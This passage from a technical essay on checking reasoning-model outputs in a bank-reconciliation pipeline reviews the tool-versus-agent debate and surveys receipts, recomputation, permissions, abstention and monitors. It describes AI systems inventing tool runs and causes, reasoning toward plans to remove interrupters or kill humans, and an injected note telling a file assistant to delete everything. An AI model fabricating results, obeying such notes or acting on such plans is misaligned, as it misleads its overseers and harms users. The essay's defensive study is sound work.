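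Yudkowsky replied that explaining is also an action. Nobody can read a search through billions of possibilities, so the program must select what to tell the user by some rule. In one example, adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient dies by suicide. The program, which has only answered a question, counts this as a cure at no cost. Yudkowsky wrote that an instruction to make suggestions without acting is "just more English" until someone specifies how the program chooses its suggestions.

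Nick Bostrom took up the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length. If a programmer gives a powerful search program only a test for success, the program may plan its own search, including where to look first and how to use its computing resources. A program that does this begins to seem "less like a mere tool and more like an agent". If it searches widely enough, it may find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, describes a program that is asked how to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, one of which is to kill all humans. A person would reject that plan at once but might accept a less obviously harmful one.

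Others argued that tools would not stay tools. *Tools want to become agents* suggests that a planner looking for the best use of its owner's resources may find that it is itself the most capable of them. Gwern argued, more practically, that a program gives better answers if it can choose what to examine and how much to compute, which the essay counts among "actions internal to a computation". Most of the essay's examples predate reasoning models, but this fairly describes a model that decides how long to think. Gwern also expected people to stop requiring human approval because it is slow. In the systems that Weng and colleagues studied, most of the traced outputs already went only to code or other models.

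Later defenders of the tool view include Drexler (2019), who proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI be thought of as a collection of services instead of a single mind with goals. In one heading, he writes that this model "abstracts functionality from implementation", which is the function assumption on a much larger scale.

Most of this dispute was about machines far more intelligent than people, which `reconcile` is not, but its setting is in some ways less favourable than the one Karnofsky described. A model with a provider-side tool has to act in order to calculate, so the developer can't simply delete the instruction to execute. Karnofsky also assumed that a person would consider the answer, whereas the next step in a pipeline may book the fee immediately. His proposal still contains the sound idea that a program without the means to carry out a plan can do less damage,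 however it arrived at the plan.

### Limits that code can enforce

A developer can't sort reasoning calls into tools and agents by their internal reasoning, because the interface doesn't show it and the chain of thought shows only part of it. But code outside the model can limit what a call may do and verify some of what it returns without access to that reasoning. This kind of separation survives the argument above, though its strength depends on the particular checks, none of which catches everything.

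### Execution records and signed receipts

If the pipeline's own harness runs the calculator, it can log every run. Basu's system, NabaOS, turns each log entry into a signed receipt. After running a tool, the harness records the tool's name, the time, digital fingerprints of the input and output, and a few facts from the result, such as a count or a price. It signs the receipt with a secret key and gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's number. The model must cite a receipt for each claim that rests on a tool. If a cited number matches no receipt, the run never happened. The model can't forge a receipt because it never sees the key.

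Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated agent replies, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2 percent of the invented tool calls, 87.6 percent of the wrong counts and 91.3 percent of the false claims that a search had found nothing. It raised false alarms on 4 percent of the clean replies. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught only 38 percent of the invented calls. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

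A genuine receipt can still be attached to the wrong claim, for example if `reconcile` cites a calculator run from last month's accounts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Actions with Receipts* by computing one fingerprint from the claim, its position in the answer, its source and the sequence of events that led to it. Swapping any of these parts breaks the match, and their checker detected 1,275 of 1,280 such swaps. A system that stored citations and logs separately caught only 18 percent of claims moved from one place to another, compared with 99 percent for the joint fingerprint.

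An intact record doesn't establish that the evidence supports the claim. Hu and colleagues also tested 16 claims written to share enough words with their source to pass a simple matching rule, and their checker accepted all 16. For `reconcile`, a receipt can prove that the statement shows a deposit of 1,985.00, but not that the missing 15.00 was a fee. Basu lists problems that receipts miss, including wrong data from the tool itself, misleading paraphrases and bad reasoning from true facts.

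The record check must compare the logged inputs with the ledger and the statement, as well as confirm that a call took place. Confirming the call alone is not enough, because the wrong arguments that Gurram planted left genuine log entries wherever the tool ran.

The pipeline can't issue receipts for tools that the provider runs, but it can read the provider's list of commands and results, which is useful evidence if the list is complete. Even the fingerprints that Hu and colleagues use require trusting that the record is complete, because they protect recorded entries but can't reveal missing ones.

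### Recomputation

Basu suggests having code repeat the calculation when no receipt exists. This works well when the same input always gives the same result. Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls to simulated tools and reproduced every result, except for dates that depended on the day of the run. Rerunning a web search wouldn't reproduce its results as reliably.

For `reconcile`, code can do the subtraction, so there is little reason to have the model report `difference`. But recomputing the difference doesn't find its cause, and it doesn't reveal that the model invented a calculator run if the figure happens to be right.

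The checking code can also be wrong. The benchmark that Gurram used listed the expected tool calls for each task, and in 360 of 945 tasks the list contradicted the question. In some cases, the program that generated the tasks had drawn one random value for the question and another for the answer. A pipeline whose checker had a mistake like this would reject correct results, and its retries would push the model towards repeating the mistake.

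### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit the damage an error can do, but they don't detect it. `reconcile` only needs to read two records, so the pipeline can send copies and leave provider-side tools turned off. The next step can draft an entry for the fee and leave amounts above 50.00 for a person to approve.

Such limits work best when they are enforced in code. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a file assistant with a tool for deleting every file and a stored note with an instruction to preserve them. A second note, written in an official tone, then contains an instruction to delete them all. Whether a model calls the tool in such tests depends on the model, the system's policy and the exact wording of the instruction. If the harness doesn't offer a delete tool, the model can't call one, whichever note it follows.

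A harness must also deal with requests for tools that don't exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the harness should look up the tool and its arguments before applying any permission rules, because those rules cover only known tools. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to coding agents, using code to check that the files and modules in a proposed command exist before the command runs. On 2,508 expert-labelled commands, 94 percent of its warnings were correct, and its combined score implies that it found about 72 percent of the invalid commands. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with almost 18 seconds for a language-model judge.

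The checker lets a command through when it can't determine whether a requirement holds, and it doesn't look for commands that run successfully but do the wrong thing. Similarly, if `reconcile` has permission to propose fees of up to 50.00, that permission also allows a false fee of 15.00.

### Abstention

Sometimes it is better not to give an answer. The model can return "unexplained", or a monitor can hold back a doubtful answer and send it to a person. Holding back answers reduces the number of wrong ones that get through even if the monitor picks them at random, so the fair comparison for a monitor is random picking.

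Gurram made this comparison for a monitor that stopped a run after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On one set of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor held back 186 answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 or so expected in a random selection of the same size. Variation between the two runs explains part of the difference, but the monitor showed no ability to pick out wrong answers. It also couldn't detect invented results when no tool had run, because it had nothing to compare them with.

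A model that is allowed to abstain will probably do so only when its reasoning turns up a doubt. If it settles on a bank fee without considering an underpayment, and the underpayment was the real cause, it will return the wrong answer.

### Ten thousand calls

The following example applies the checks to 10,000 calls to `reconcile`, with a calculator that the pipeline's harness runs and logs. All the rates are assumptions, and each faulty call has only one fault. The checker's rule still requires a cause for every gap.

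The schema check covers the fields, their types and whether `balanced` agrees with `difference`. The record check finds 94 percent of invented calculator runs, as Basu's system did. It also compares the calculator's result with `difference`, which finds 60 cases where the model copied the result wrongly. The reader, a model with access to the full chain of thought, finds 60 percent of unsupported causes and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound results, as the second monitor in the previous section did.

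| Result of the call | Calls | Found by schema | Found by record check | Found by recomputation | Flagged by reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed or cut off | 100 | 100 | not run | not run | not run |
| Wrong `difference` | 300 | 0 | 60 | 300 | 120 |
| Right `difference`, invented calculator run | 200 | 0 | 188 | 0 | 100 |
| Right `difference`, unsupported cause | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
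| Right `difference`, payment matched to the wrong customer | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Sound | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 450 |

With the schema check alone, the pipeline accepts 9,900 results, of which 900 (9.1 percent) are faulty. Adding the record check and recomputation reduces this to 412 faulty results out of 9,412, or 4.4 percent. Both run in ordinary code and, under these assumptions, reject no sound results.

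If the reader misses faults independently of the record check, it finds another 186 faults and leaves 226 among 8,776 accepted results (2.6 percent). It also flags 450 sound results. A person would need 53 hours to review all 636 flagged results at five minutes each, and about seven in ten would be false alarms.

The developer could instead drop the rule that every gap must have a cause. Suppose the model then returns "unexplained" in 200 of the 250 cases where it would have made up a cause, and also in 300 cases where it could have found the real one. Without the reader, the pipeline accepts 8,912 results, of which 212 (2.4 percent) are faulty, and a person has 500 unexplained gaps to look into. This is slightly better than the outcome with the reader and takes less work. But if only 100 of the 250 made-up causes disappeared, 3.5 percent of accepted results would be faulty, and using the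 reader would be more accurate.

Permissions don't change any of these counts, but they limit how much money the pipeline can misbook. If it can book at most 50.00 without approval, the 50 unsupported causes that remain after the rule change can lead it to misbook at most 2,500.00.

Most of the other remaining faults are payments matched to the wrong customer. Suppose the ledger lists 500.00 from each of two customers, but only one deposit of 500.00 has reached the bank. The `difference` of 500.00 is correct whichever payment is missing, the calculator really ran, and the model may have reasoned honestly and still picked the wrong customer. If the statement doesn't name the payer, asking the bank for the name would help more than a better reader.
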